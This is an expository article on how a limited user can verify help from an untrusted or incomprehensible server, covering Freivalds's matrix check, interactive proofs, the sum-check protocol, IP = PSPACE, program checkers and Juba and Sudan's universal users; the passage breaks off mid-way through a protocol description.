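# Goal-oriented communication with an untrusted server: how a limited user can check help instead of trusting it, and the link to delegation of computation

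## The problem: using a helper one can neither match nor trust

Goal-oriented communication is a theory in theoretical computer science of how one party, the user, achieves a goal by exchanging messages with another, the server. The theory does not assume that the server is honest, competent or even able to understand the user's messages. A neighbouring field, delegation of computation, deals with users who want the result of a long calculation and ask the server for evidence that the result is right. Both fields concern which goals a user can reach without assuming that the server acts in good faith.

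*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) opens with two everyday examples. In the first, a laptop sends a calculation that is too heavy for it to a supercomputer, without knowing the language in which the supercomputer accepts jobs. In the second, a computer has an image to print but does not know the printer's file format. The supercomputer is far more powerful than the laptop. The printer may well be less powerful than the computer, but it can put ink on paper, which the computer cannot do. A user may therefore need help because it lacks computing power or because it has no direct means to act.

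### Three ways for help to fail

Sometimes the server cannot do what the user wants. A printer with no colour ink cannot print a colour photograph, whatever instructions the computer sends. At best, the user can notice this and look for help elsewhere.

A capable server may also return a wrong result, through error or deceit. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (Thaler, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) considers both possibilities, describing an untrusted server that may be "deliberately deceptive" or "simply buggy or inept". In one of its examples, a hospital hands its patients' records to a cloud company and needs to know that no record has gone missing or changed. Fraud and accident can be treated together here because a check that holds against any deliberate deception also holds against a faulty memory chip, so the hospital does not need to judge the company's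 motives.

Misunderstanding is a separate problem, because it can prevent even a capable, honest server from helping. Claude Shannon's standard mathematical theory of communication deals with noise on the line and assumes that the two ends already share a protocol. Goldreich and colleagues observe that in both of their cases the line is now rarely the main source of failure. The printer can receive every bit intact and still fill a hundred sheets with stray symbols because it treated image data as text.

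These failures can look much alike to the user, who sees only that nothing useful came back. This is a good reason to rely on checking the result rather than on knowing the server. If a check fails, the user can put the request another way, and if every way fails, try another server. Goldreich and colleagues describe the basic method as "try and check", in which the user goes through the possible formats until one produces the right page. They call the user's ability to tell whether the goal is being reached "sensing", which they define precisely in their general theory. Sensing whether the printer worked takes a camera or a person at the paper tray, while checking the calculation takes further calculation, and the difficulty is how much of it is needed.

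### Checking can cost less than computing

A user can always check a calculation by redoing it, but then, as Thaler and colleagues point out, the server serves no purpose. The check has to take much less computation than the job. The easiest way to see that this is possible is a test for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get the entry in a given row and column of the product AB, one multiplies that row of A, entry by entry, with that column of B and adds the results. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Then AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The last entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose the server returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

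The user tosses a coin for each column and writes the results as a vector r of zeros and ones. The user then computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Cr. If C really were the product, the two would agree for every r. Here there are four equally likely vectors:

| Random vector r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
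| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

One trial catches the false entry with probability 1/2. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a short argument that one trial catches any wrong matrix, of any size, with probability at least 1/2. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d. With all the other coins fixed, switching the coin for d's column from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in d's row by d. That entry therefore cannot be zero both times, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error.

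Each trial uses fresh random coin flips, so the trials are independent. A correct matrix always passes, while a wrong one passes all k trials with probability at most 2 to the power −k (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). With twenty trials, that probability is less than one in a million.

This check saves no work for 2×2 matrices, but it does for large ones. Multiplying two n×n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, while each trial of the check takes three matrix-vector products of about n² multiplications each. For n = 1,000, the full product takes a billion multiplications and a trial takes about three million, so twenty trials take about 6% of the work of computing the product.

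For large enough matrices, the random check takes fewer steps than any possible method of multiplying them. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the search for faster methods from 1969, when Volker Strassen multiplied 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, to a method by OpenAI whose number of steps grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that no method has a smaller exponent. A computer can check the proof line by line, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records an independent rebuild that passed two separate checking programs.

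Chen argues, in a proof whose core generative AI developed, that a check that uses no randomness and must be right on all real-number matrices has the same exponent as multiplying them. In a randomized check, the user must toss the coins after the server has committed to C. If the server knew in advance that r would be (1, 1), it could add 1 to one entry of C and subtract 1 from the other entry in the same row, and the two errors would cancel.

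The check is just as useful against misunderstanding. Suppose the server is honest and accurate but reads and writes its tables column by column, while the user goes row by row. The user will then read the server's reply as BA, with rows (23, 34) and (31, 46). Three of the four vectors show that this is not AB. The user can then send the two matrices in the opposite order and get back AB, which passes every trial, without having to find out which convention the server follows.

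### Sorting problems by difficulty

To say which calculations allow such checks, complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they demand. It mostly works with decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer for every input, such as "is AB equal to C?". A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method is an example, at about n² steps. For n = 100 that means 10,000 steps, whereas a procedure that needs 2 to the power n steps would take about 10 to the power 30. The classes that matter most for the theory of untrusted helpers are these:

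| Class | Decision problems that belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Some procedure always answers correctly in polynomial time | Does a road map contain a route between two given towns? |
| BPP | Some procedure that tosses coins runs in polynomial time and answers every input correctly with probability at least 2/3 | Are two long algebraic formulas equal for all values of their variables? (Put in random numbers and compare.) |
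| NP | Every yes has a short certificate that a polynomial-time procedure can check | Can a row of on/off switches meet a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off"? (The certificate is the setting.) |
| PSPACE | Some procedure answers correctly with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the player to move force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on an n×n board? |
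| EXP | Some procedure answers correctly within 2 to the power of a polynomial in n steps | The same question for chess on an n×n board, with no rule that ends long games as draws |

Hex players fill one empty cell per turn, so a game on an n×n board lasts at most n² moves. A program can explore one line of play at a time, remember only that line, and reuse the memory for the next. A chess game on a large board can last exponentially many moves, so this method no longer works.

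P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXP; BPP also lies inside PSPACE. Mathematicians know that P and EXP differ, but not whether P and NP do. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, points out that nobody has therefore shown, in this broad sense, that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Matrix products show that checking is easier for only a single problem, and by a modest gap. The general question was still open when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, wrote about it on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing warm-up for P ≠ NP.

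Two more tools let a user get one kind of help out of another. A reduction is a fast way to translate one problem into another without changing the answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match can be translated into a problem about switches. Each country gets three switches, one per colour. Exactly one of them must be on, and neighbours must never both have the switch for the same colour on. Some setting of the switches meets these conditions exactly when three colours suffice, so a server that can only solve switch problems can still help with maps. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Hex is complete for PSPACE, so a perfect Hex player could answer any question in PSPACE once somebody had translated it into a Hex position.

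An oracle is a black box that answers each query in a single step without showing how. A user can check some answers from an oracle that reports only whether a list of switch conditions can be met. The user first asks about the original list. If the answer is yes, the user adds the condition "switch 1 is on" and asks again. The user keeps this condition if the answer is yes, changes it to "off" if the answer is no, and then does the same for each remaining switch. This produces a complete setting, which the user can test against the original list. If the oracle's first yes was false, no setting meets the conditions, so the test will fail. But a false no leaves the user with nothing to test, because the definition of NP guarantees certificates only for yes answers.

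### Interactive proofs

A user can get evidence by questioning the server even where no certificate is known. Suppose a user who cannot tell red from green holds two balls, and the server says that their colours differ. The user hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A server that sees colour can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical, any server can only guess, and its chance of being right in all ten of ten rounds is about one in a thousand. Ten correct answers therefore give the user strong evidence that the colours differ, even though the user cannot see the difference.

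The general definition gives the user the name verifier and the server the name prover. Let L be the set of inputs for which the right answer is yes. An interactive proof for L is a verifier V that may toss coins, exchanges messages with a prover, and accepts or rejects each input x after a number of its own steps polynomial in the length of x, with these two properties:

- Completeness: for every x in L there is a prover P such that Pr[V accepts x after the exchange with P] ≥ 2/3.
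- Soundness: for every x not in L and every prover P* whatsoever, Pr[V accepts x after the exchange with P*] ≤ 1/3.

The probabilities are over V's coin tosses, and the definition puts no limit on the prover's computing power. The verifier does not have to trust the prover, because soundness must hold for every prover, including one that lies, malfunctions or sends nonsense. The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention. A verifier that repeats the whole exchange a hundred times and takes the majority result errs with probability below 1/100, and further repetition shrinks the error exponentially. The matrix check is a very simple case of the definition, because the claimed product is part of the input and the prover does not need to send anything. A true product passes with probability 1, and after two trials a false one passes with probability at most 1/4.

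Kalai explains that the verifier must toss coins because, if its questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out in advance and send the entire conversation as one document. That document would be a certificate, so the verifier could check only claims in NP. Interaction matters because some questions are useful only if the prover cannot prepare its answers in advance. The server with the balls, for example, has to reply after the hidden swap, so a letter written beforehand would not work. A verifier who tosses coins only after receiving a single letter probably gains little, since most complexity theorists expect the resulting class to be no larger than NP.

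Together, the two ingredients let a user check much more. By 1992, researchers had used the sum-check protocol to show that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. A user with polynomial time and a supply of random coins can therefore check a server's claim that a Hex position is lost, even though the number of possible continuations is astronomical. But the definition of an interactive proof assumes that the prover and verifier already share a language. It requires that some honest prover exist, but doesn't limit how long that prover may work. It also covers only true and false statements, which don't directly help a computer that needs a page printed.

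## Interactive proofs and program checkers, 1985 to 1992

Two papers at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing in 1985 independently proposed that a proof could be a conversation. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wanted to measure how much a proof reveals besides the truth of the statement. They compare an NP certificate to a proof in a book, whose author has to answer every possible question in advance, and their own proofs to a lecture, where listeners can ask questions at the crucial points.

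In their first example, a server proves to a user that 7 is not a square in arithmetic on remainders after division by 15. The eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14, and their squares all leave remainder 1 or 4. The proof is a series of challenges. In each one, the user picks one of the eight numbers at random, squares it, and tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply the result by 7. The user sends only the remainder, and the server has to say how the coin fell. The remainder is 1 or 4 without the extra factor and 7 or 13 with it, so the server can always tell. If the server made the same claim about 4, which is a square, the user would multiply by 4 instead of 7. The remainder would then be 1 or 4 with equal probability however the coin fell, and the server could only guess.

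Anyone can list the squares modulo 15, but for a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to tell squares from non-squares without its prime factors. The server could prove its claim by sending those factors, but this would tell the user far more than the user asked. Goldwasser and colleagues then constructed a more elaborate version that reveals essentially nothing except that the claim is true, which founded the study of zero-knowledge proofs. They also remark that the user has to trust only its own coin tosses.

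László Babai came to the subject from group theory, the algebra of symmetries. He wanted to show that certain problems about groups of matrices lie as little above NP as possible. In his version, King Arthur tosses coins in full view of Merlin, a wizard of unlimited intellect whom he does not trust. In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any proof with hidden coins has a counterpart with open ones. This is surprising because open coins seem to make proofs weaker. In the test with the number 7, for example, a server that saw the coin could report it.

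The conversion relies on counting. In the example, four different remainders can occur if the number is not a square, and only two if it is, so the server can prove its claim by proving that the set of possible messages is large. Babai and Moran (1988) describe how to do this with open coins. The user announces a random rule that admits only a small share of all conceivable messages, and the server must produce an admitted message that belongs to the set. A server succeeds more often when the set is larger, and repeating the test makes the difference clear.

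### What theorists expected before 1989

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, credit Babai and Endre Szemerédi with the first interactive proofs for problems not known to be in NP, namely problems about matrix groups. A better-known example, by Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson, works like the test with the two coloured balls, but uses two networks of points and lines. The server claims that no relabelling of the points turns one network into the other. The user secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels, and asks the server which network it was.

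These were isolated cases, and most theorists thought that conversation added little to NP. The natural test was a claim that no setting of some switches meets a list of conditions, because the definition of NP doesn't guarantee a certificate for such a claim. Problems whose "no" answers have certificates form the class coNP, so the question was whether every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

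Several results suggested that interactive proofs could not cover all of coNP. Babai and Moran proved that any interactive proof with a fixed number of messages can be reduced to two, in which the user sends some coin tosses and the server replies. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos then showed that such short proofs could not cover coNP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapsed. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe that the classes are all different. For conversations whose length grows with the input, Lance Fortnow and Sipser found an oracle that, if everyone may consult it, leaves some coNP problems without any interactive proof.

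The oracle result turned out to be a poor guide. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes how new results overturned the consensus within a month. On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan told a few colleagues by e-mail that a user could check a very hard function, the permanent, by questioning several servers that cannot talk to one another. Fortnow asked whether one server would be enough. By 11 December he, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a one-server protocol, which they sent out two days later. Babai guesses that at least a dozen people then raced to extend it to all of PSPACE. Adi Shamir was the first to succeed, on 26 December. The new proofs do not relativize, so Fortnow and Sipser's oracle does not contradict them.

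To compute the permanent of an n×n table, one picks an entry from each row, all in different columns, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all n! ways of picking. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and a 1 marks each job a worker can do, the permanent counts the ways to fill every job. Leslie Valiant proved that a fast method for the permanent would also count the solutions to any problem in NP. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives a protocol in which the server states the permanents of smaller and smaller tables until a single entry is left, which the user can read.

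An n×n permanent depends on n smaller ones, so checking each one separately would create far too many claims. Lund and colleagues merge the claims. Suppose the server has stated the permanents of two tables A and B, and at least one value is false. The user asks for the permanent of (1 − t)A + tB as a polynomial in t. The polynomial must match the server's earlier values at t = 0 and t = 1, so a server that lied before has to send a wrong polynomial. A wrong polynomial almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random t, so the user picks such a t and has only the claim about that value left to check. For a 10×10 table of zeros and ones, a cheating server gets through the whole protocol with probability below 0.03%.

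### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol is a simpler form of the same idea, in which the server's claim is about a sum instead of a permanent. It works in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For a prime p, the numbers 0 to p − 1 form a field if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. The protocol relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d in one variable take the same value at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d zeros.

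Let g be a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each. The server claims that H is the sum of g(x₁, ..., xₘ) over all 2 to the power m ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The user could add up the terms, but with a hundred variables there are about 10 to the power 30 of them. They proceed as follows:

1. The server leaves the first variable open, sums g over the 0/1 values of all the others, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁(X).
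2. The user checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. The user then picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the server.
3. The server now has to defend the value g₁(r₁), which should be the sum of g(r₁, x₂, ..., xₘ) over the remaining variables. It leaves x₂ open and sends g₂(X). The user checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and sends a random r₂.
4. They continue until every variable has a random value. The user then computes g(r₁, ..., rₘ) without help and accepts only if it equals gₘ(rₘ).

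This example uses the field of 17 elements and the polynomial g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2. Its four values at 0/1 inputs are 2, 2, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 13. An honest server's first message is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = (X + 2) + (4X + 2) = 5X + 4. The user's random challenges are 5 and 3. The table shows the exchange with an honest server and with one that claims the sum is 14, with all arithmetic modulo 17.

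| Step | Honest server | Server that claims 14 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 4 | 6X + 4 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Its value at challenge 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Second message | 15Y + 7 | Y + 8 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 8 + 9 = 0 |
| Its value at challenge 3 | 1 | 11 |
| The user's own value of g(5, 3) | 1, so the user accepts | 1, so the user rejects |

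The false claim passes every check until the last. The server cannot send the honest message, 5X + 4, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13 and not to the claimed total, so it sends 6X + 4. The two messages agree only at X = 0. If the user had drawn 0 as the first challenge, both would have given 4, and the server could have answered truthfully from then on without being caught. Any other first challenge leaves the server with a false claim about a shorter sum. Its second message, Y + 8, agrees with the honest 15Y + 7 only at Y = 11. The server therefore escapes detection with probability 1/17 + (16/17)(1/17) = 33/289, or about 11.4%.

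The same reasoning gives the general bound. A server that starts with a false claim must send a wrong polynomial. In each round, the probability that the random challenge hits a point where the wrong polynomial agrees with the right one is at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. If this never happens, the server ends up claiming a false value for g at a single point, which the user detects by computing g there. Over m rounds, the chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most md/|F|. In the example this is 2/17, or about 11.8%. With a prime near 2^61 in place of 17, it would be below 10^−18.

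The standard sum-check protocol needs exact arithmetic, but many programs round intermediate results. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues let the user accept a small discrepancy δ in each round. The server's chance of getting a false initial claim accepted falls as the claim's error grows relative to δ.

### From sums to PSPACE

To check the server's claim that no switch setting meets every condition, the user turns the list of conditions into a polynomial. The variable xᵢ is 1 if switch i is on and 0 if it is off. The condition "switch 1 is on or switch 4 is off" becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)x₄, which is 0 if switch 1 is off and switch 4 is on, and 1 otherwise. The product of all such expressions is 1 for a setting that meets every condition and 0 for any other, so its sum over all settings is the number of solutions. The server's claim is true exactly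 when this sum is 0, which the user can test with sum-check.

The prime must be larger than the number of settings, so that a positive count cannot leave remainder 0 when divided by it. With a hundred switches, 400 conditions that mention each switch at most once, and a prime just above 2 to the power 100, the polynomial has degree at most 400 in each variable. A server that falsely claims there is no solution therefore escapes detection with probability at most 100 × 400 divided by the prime, or about 3 in 10 to the power 26. This settles the question about coNP. But the proof is harder for the server than the original problem, because the server must know the exact number of solutions, not just whether one exists.

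Proofs for PSPACE must handle claims that alternate between "some" and "every". For example, a player has a winning position in Hex if there is some move such that, for every reply, there is some further move, and so on. Shamir translates these claims into arithmetic too, adding the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 for "some" and multiplying them for "every". The final number is positive if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

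However, multiplying P(x, 0) by P(x, 1) can double the degree in x, so after fifty such steps a single message could have around 10^15 coefficients. As Babai explains, Shamir first rewrites the claim so that each variable passes through at most two "every" steps before a fresh copy replaces it. The degree then grows only in proportion to the length of the claim. Alexander Shen later found another method, which replaces every higher power of x with x itself. This doesn't change any value at 0 or 1, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, and extra rounds let the user check the replacement.

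The numbers can also become far too long to write down, so the user and server work with remainders modulo a prime. The value of a true claim is positive but could still leave remainder 0, so Shamir lets the server choose a prime of manageable length that avoids this and prove that it is prime. The choice cannot help a cheating server, because the value of a false claim is 0, which leaves remainder 0 for every prime. This gives every problem in PSPACE an interactive proof.

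Interactive proofs cannot solve any problem outside PSPACE. Given an input, a program with polynomial memory can compute the best chance that any server has of convincing the user. It treats the possible conversations as a tree. Where the user speaks, the program averages the values of the possible messages, weighted by the probability that the user's coins produce each one. Where the server speaks, it takes the highest value. Each conversation has polynomial length, so polynomial memory is enough, as in the search through Hex positions. This chance is at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no, so the program can tell which answer is right. Researchers write the two results together as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

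### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), considered a user who has a program instead of a server. Testing a program on a thousand inputs says little about the next one, and a formal proof that a large program is correct is hard to produce. They proposed to check each answer as it comes. A checker for a function f is a randomized procedure that takes an input x and may run the program P on any inputs it likes, with these guarantees:

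- If P computes f correctly on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability.
- If P(x) differs from f(x), the checker reports a fault with high probability, whatever P does on other inputs.

If a program P meant to compute f is right on input x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to run faster than any program for f, not counting the time P takes, so that it cannot simply recompute f. In the theory of goal-oriented communication, such a checker can serve as the user's sensing.

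Freivalds's test for matrix products is a checker that never needs to run the program P a second time. A checker for whether two networks are the same up to relabelling does need further runs. If P outputs no, the checker uses the shuffling test of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, running P in each trial on the shuffled network and the first one to see whether it reports a match. If the original no was wrong, P fails each trial with probability 1/2. If P outputs yes, the checker uses further runs to find a relabelling point by point, and then tests that relabelling.

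An interactive proof yields a checker when the honest prover only has to answer questions about the function being checked, because the program can then serve as the prover. Lund and colleagues point out that this is true of their protocol. If a program gives the permanent of a table, the checker can query it for the other permanents the protocol needs, and conclude either that the answer is right or that the program fails on some table. Shamir's proof gives checkers for PSPACE-complete problems. The proof for switches does not give checkers for NP-complete problems, because a program that only determines whether a solution exists cannot directly supply the counts. Babai listed checkers for these problems as an open question in 1990.

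Lund and colleagues name a line of work on correcting faulty programs as the inspiration for their protocol. Richard Lipton, using an idea of Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, had shown how to repair a program that gets the permanent right for most tables but not all. To find the permanent of an n×n table A, one picks a random table B and runs the program on A + B, A + 2B, and so on up to A + (n + 1)B. Each of these looks completely random on its own, so the program is probably right about all of them. The permanent of A + tB is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so its values at these n + 1 points determine it, and its value at t = 0 is the permanent of A.

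### Why a program is easier to check than a prover

Unlike a program without memory, which gives the same answer to a question whatever the user asked before, a prover can adapt its answers to the conversation so far. This makes some lies much easier to sustain.

Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so no colouring with three colours gives every pair of neighbours different colours. Suppose a helper claims to have one. The user picks one of the six borders at random and asks for the colours of the two countries, one at a time. If the helper is a prover that remembers the first question, it can always answer "red" and then "blue", and the user will never catch it. If it is a memoryless program, its answers in effect fix one colour for each country. At least one border then has the same colour on both sides, so each trial detects the false claim with probability at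 least 1/6. After a hundred trials, the program's chance of going undetected is at most about one in 80 million.

A user can get much the same commitment from two provers that cannot communicate, an arrangement that Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988. The user asks the first prover all the questions and asks the second prover just one of them, chosen at random. The second prover sees only that question, so its answers work like a fixed table, and the first prover risks a contradiction whenever its own answer differs from that table.

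Checking random borders is no longer enough when a short rule describes a map with exponentially many countries, because the user would almost never pick a single bad border. Babai, Fortnow and Lund solved this problem in January 1990 by requiring the provers to extend the table of colours to a low-degree polynomial. The user tests at random points that the table is close to such a polynomial, then uses sum-check to add up the violations on all borders at once. Their method covers every problem whose yes answers have certificates of up to exponential length, a class called NEXP that contains EXP.

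It also gives checkers for EXP-complete problems, such as deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n×n board. A user can therefore check the verdict of a memoryless chess program, whereas a single prover that adapts its answers to earlier queries can prove such verdicts only if EXP equals PSPACE. This advantage depends on the program having no memory, and a remote service that logs its queries can adapt as a prover does.

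### One reliable PC and many supercomputers

In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy extended these methods from exponential problems to ordinary long computations. They suggested that one reliable personal computer could monitor a group of supercomputers, even if nobody had verified the supercomputers' software or tested their hardware, because only the small checking program on the PC would have to be correct.

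In their scheme, the supercomputer writes a redundant record of its computation, so that a record of a wrong computation has errors in many places. The PC then checks a few random places. The PC's running time is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows like a fixed power of the logarithm of the number of steps in the computation. For a computation of a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, so if the power were three, the check would take on the order of 64,000 steps.

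A check this fast cannot read the whole input. If the job is to add a million numbers and the supercomputer changes one of them before it starts, the rest of the record may be perfect, and a PC that looks at a few thousand places will probably miss the change. The method therefore needs the input in an error-correcting code, a redundant form in which the encodings of any two different inputs differ in a large share of their places. One way to make such a code is to treat the input as some of the values of a low-degree polynomial and list the polynomial's values at many more points. A change to one number then alters most of the list. The user cannot trust the supercomputer to do this encoding, so a user who starts with an ordinary input has to read all of it once to encode it.

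Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, note that the amount of work is what a user would want, since the server's work is only polynomial in the length of the computation. But the user must be able to inspect any part of a very long record that the server can no longer change. If the server can make up each entry on request, it can adapt its answers like the prover with the map. Kilian and Micali soon used cryptography to prevent the server from changing its record, in proofs that are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

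Without cryptography, a user with a single server and no fixed record had to rely on the proofs behind IP = PSPACE, which required far too much work from the honest prover. To show that a long computation is correct, these proofs show that there is a halfway memory state for which both halves run correctly, and then split each half in the same way. With S bits of memory, each level of splitting adds about S variables. There can be about S levels, and the prover has to sum over all combinations of the variables' values.

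Kalai puts the prover's time in the original protocols at around 2 to the power S², where S is the number of bits of memory the computation uses. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) gives it as at least 2 to the power S log S. A computation of a million steps needs about 20 bits just to keep track of its place. With S at 20, the lower figure is about 10 to the power 26 steps, and Kalai's is about 10 to the power 120. No server could finish the proof, even though the user could check the result quickly.

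## Getting computational help without a common language: Juba and Sudan, 2007 to 2008

An interactive proof protects the user against a server that lies, but it assumes that the server understands the questions. In February 2007 Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan, both at MIT, dropped that assumption in a draft titled *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007). They begin with an extraterrestrial named Alice who contacts a human named Bob by radio, and they ask whether Bob could ever understand her.

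Juba and Sudan also had a practical motive. A computer can use a new printer only after somebody who knows both machines has written a driver. They complain that computers spend more and more time downloading such software, and that it brings errors and viruses with it. They wanted to know whether two machines could work together without this third party. The published version, *Universal semantic communication I* (Juba and Sudan, 2008), appeared at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in May 2008.

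In Juba and Sudan's model, the user, Bob, can toss coins and works in polynomial time. He wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him, such as whether his computer has a virus. Alice is the server, and her computing power may be unlimited. They take turns sending strings of bits, and each can tell when the other has finished, but they have not agreed on what any string means.

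### An answer instead of a dictionary

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to other worlds that teaches its vocabulary by example. The sender represents a number by that many pulses. To introduce the equals sign, the sender transmits a new signal between two groups of three pulses, then between two groups of five, and continues until a "humanlike" recipient works out what it means. Juba and Sudan object that Freudenthal never defined his setting precisely. Without a definition, nobody can prove that the lesson works or calculate how many examples it takes.

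Requiring a full translation is also too strict. Suppose Alice consistently swaps opposites like these, saying "left" when she means right and "clockwise" when she means counter-clockwise. If Bob has no outside way to check these words, the conversation makes sense to both of them and neither notices the swap. Any reasonable definition of success has to include this conversation, because Bob can't tell it from a successful one. But the definition can't include every conversation, because then Alice could succeed by saying nothing.

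Juba and Sudan avoid this problem by asking what Bob wants from the conversation. If he wants to know whether an input x belongs to a set L, he succeeds if he reliably gets the right answer, whatever he thinks Alice meant.

They describe this setting as the "dual" of interactive proofs, because the user has no particular reason to distrust the server but doesn't understand it. With complete trust and understanding, an all-powerful server could simply tell the user the answer to any question. Losing either one turns out to cost the user the same amount, and losing both costs no more:

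| The user understands the server | The user trusts the server | Problems the user can decide with an all-powerful, helpful server |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All |
| Yes | No | Those in PSPACE |
| No | Yes | Those in PSPACE |
| No | No | Those in PSPACE |

### Helpful servers and universal users

No user can get help from a server that stays silent or sends random bits, so the theory has to exclude such servers. But it can't require the server and user to share a language, because the problem is how to get help without one. Juba and Sudan require only that the server be able to help some user.

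They treat a server A as a rule that determines its next message, possibly with some randomness, from all the messages so far. A helps a user B decide L if, for every input x, B ends the conversation with the right answer with probability at least 2/3. The definition of helpfulness is then:

- A server is L-helpful if there is some polynomial-time user B′ such that, after every possible history of earlier messages, the server helps B′ decide L.

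B′ may have the server's language built in. A printer is helpful in the same sense if some computer can print with it.

The condition about earlier messages excludes servers that know the answers but hide them. Suppose a server draws a secret random bit for each round and reverses its answer whenever that round's bit is 1. A user program containing the first secret bit could ask its question in the first round and decode the reply, so without the condition the server would count as L-helpful. But to a user who doesn't know the bits, the replies look like coin tosses. Trial and error doesn't help either, because each attempt uses up a round, and by the time the user tries the program with the right first bit, the first round is over.

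The condition also excludes some servers that are useful in practice, such as one that hangs up for good after a single malformed message. Juba and Sudan acknowledge that it restricts the server somewhat, but consider it a simple way to handle behaviour that changes over time. When they restated the published result in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010), they expressed the same idea as a requirement that the server be able to help from any internal state in which the user might find it.

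A user B is L-universal if it has these two properties:

- Completeness: with every L-helpful server, B decides L, in an expected time that is polynomial in the length of x.
- Soundness: with every server whatsoever, and for every x, B gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3.

Juba and Sudan defend soundness as a natural precaution ("Trust, but check"), although it may seem out of place in a theory about misunderstanding. They also prove that giving it up would not let the user solve any harder problems.

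### Trying every interpreter

Juba and Sudan's main theorem is that an L-universal user exists for every PSPACE-complete problem L. The user tries every program that might translate between it and the server, and uses an interactive proof to detect when one works.

In this construction, an interpreter is a program that takes a question about L, exchanges messages with the server, and outputs yes or no. B′ in the definition of helpfulness is an interpreter that works. The user doesn't know which program B′ is, but every program is a finite string of symbols, so the user can go through them all in order.

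The server also has to supply a proof, although it may not be designed for interactive proofs. The claims "x is in L" and "x is not in L" both have interactive proofs in which the prover sends one bit at a time. Polynomial memory is enough to work out which bit gives the verifier the best chance of accepting, so "Is the best next bit a 1?" is a question in PSPACE. Because L is PSPACE-complete, the user can translate that question into one about L. Any server that answers questions about L correctly can therefore serve as the prover.

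Writing L(x) = 1 if x is in L and L(x) = 0 otherwise, the user proceeds as follows:

1. It picks an interpreter, a time limit t, and a guess b for the value of L(x).
2. It runs the verifier for the claim "L(x) = b". Whenever the verifier needs a bit from the prover, the user translates the request into a question about L and gives it to the interpreter, which has t steps to get an answer from the server.
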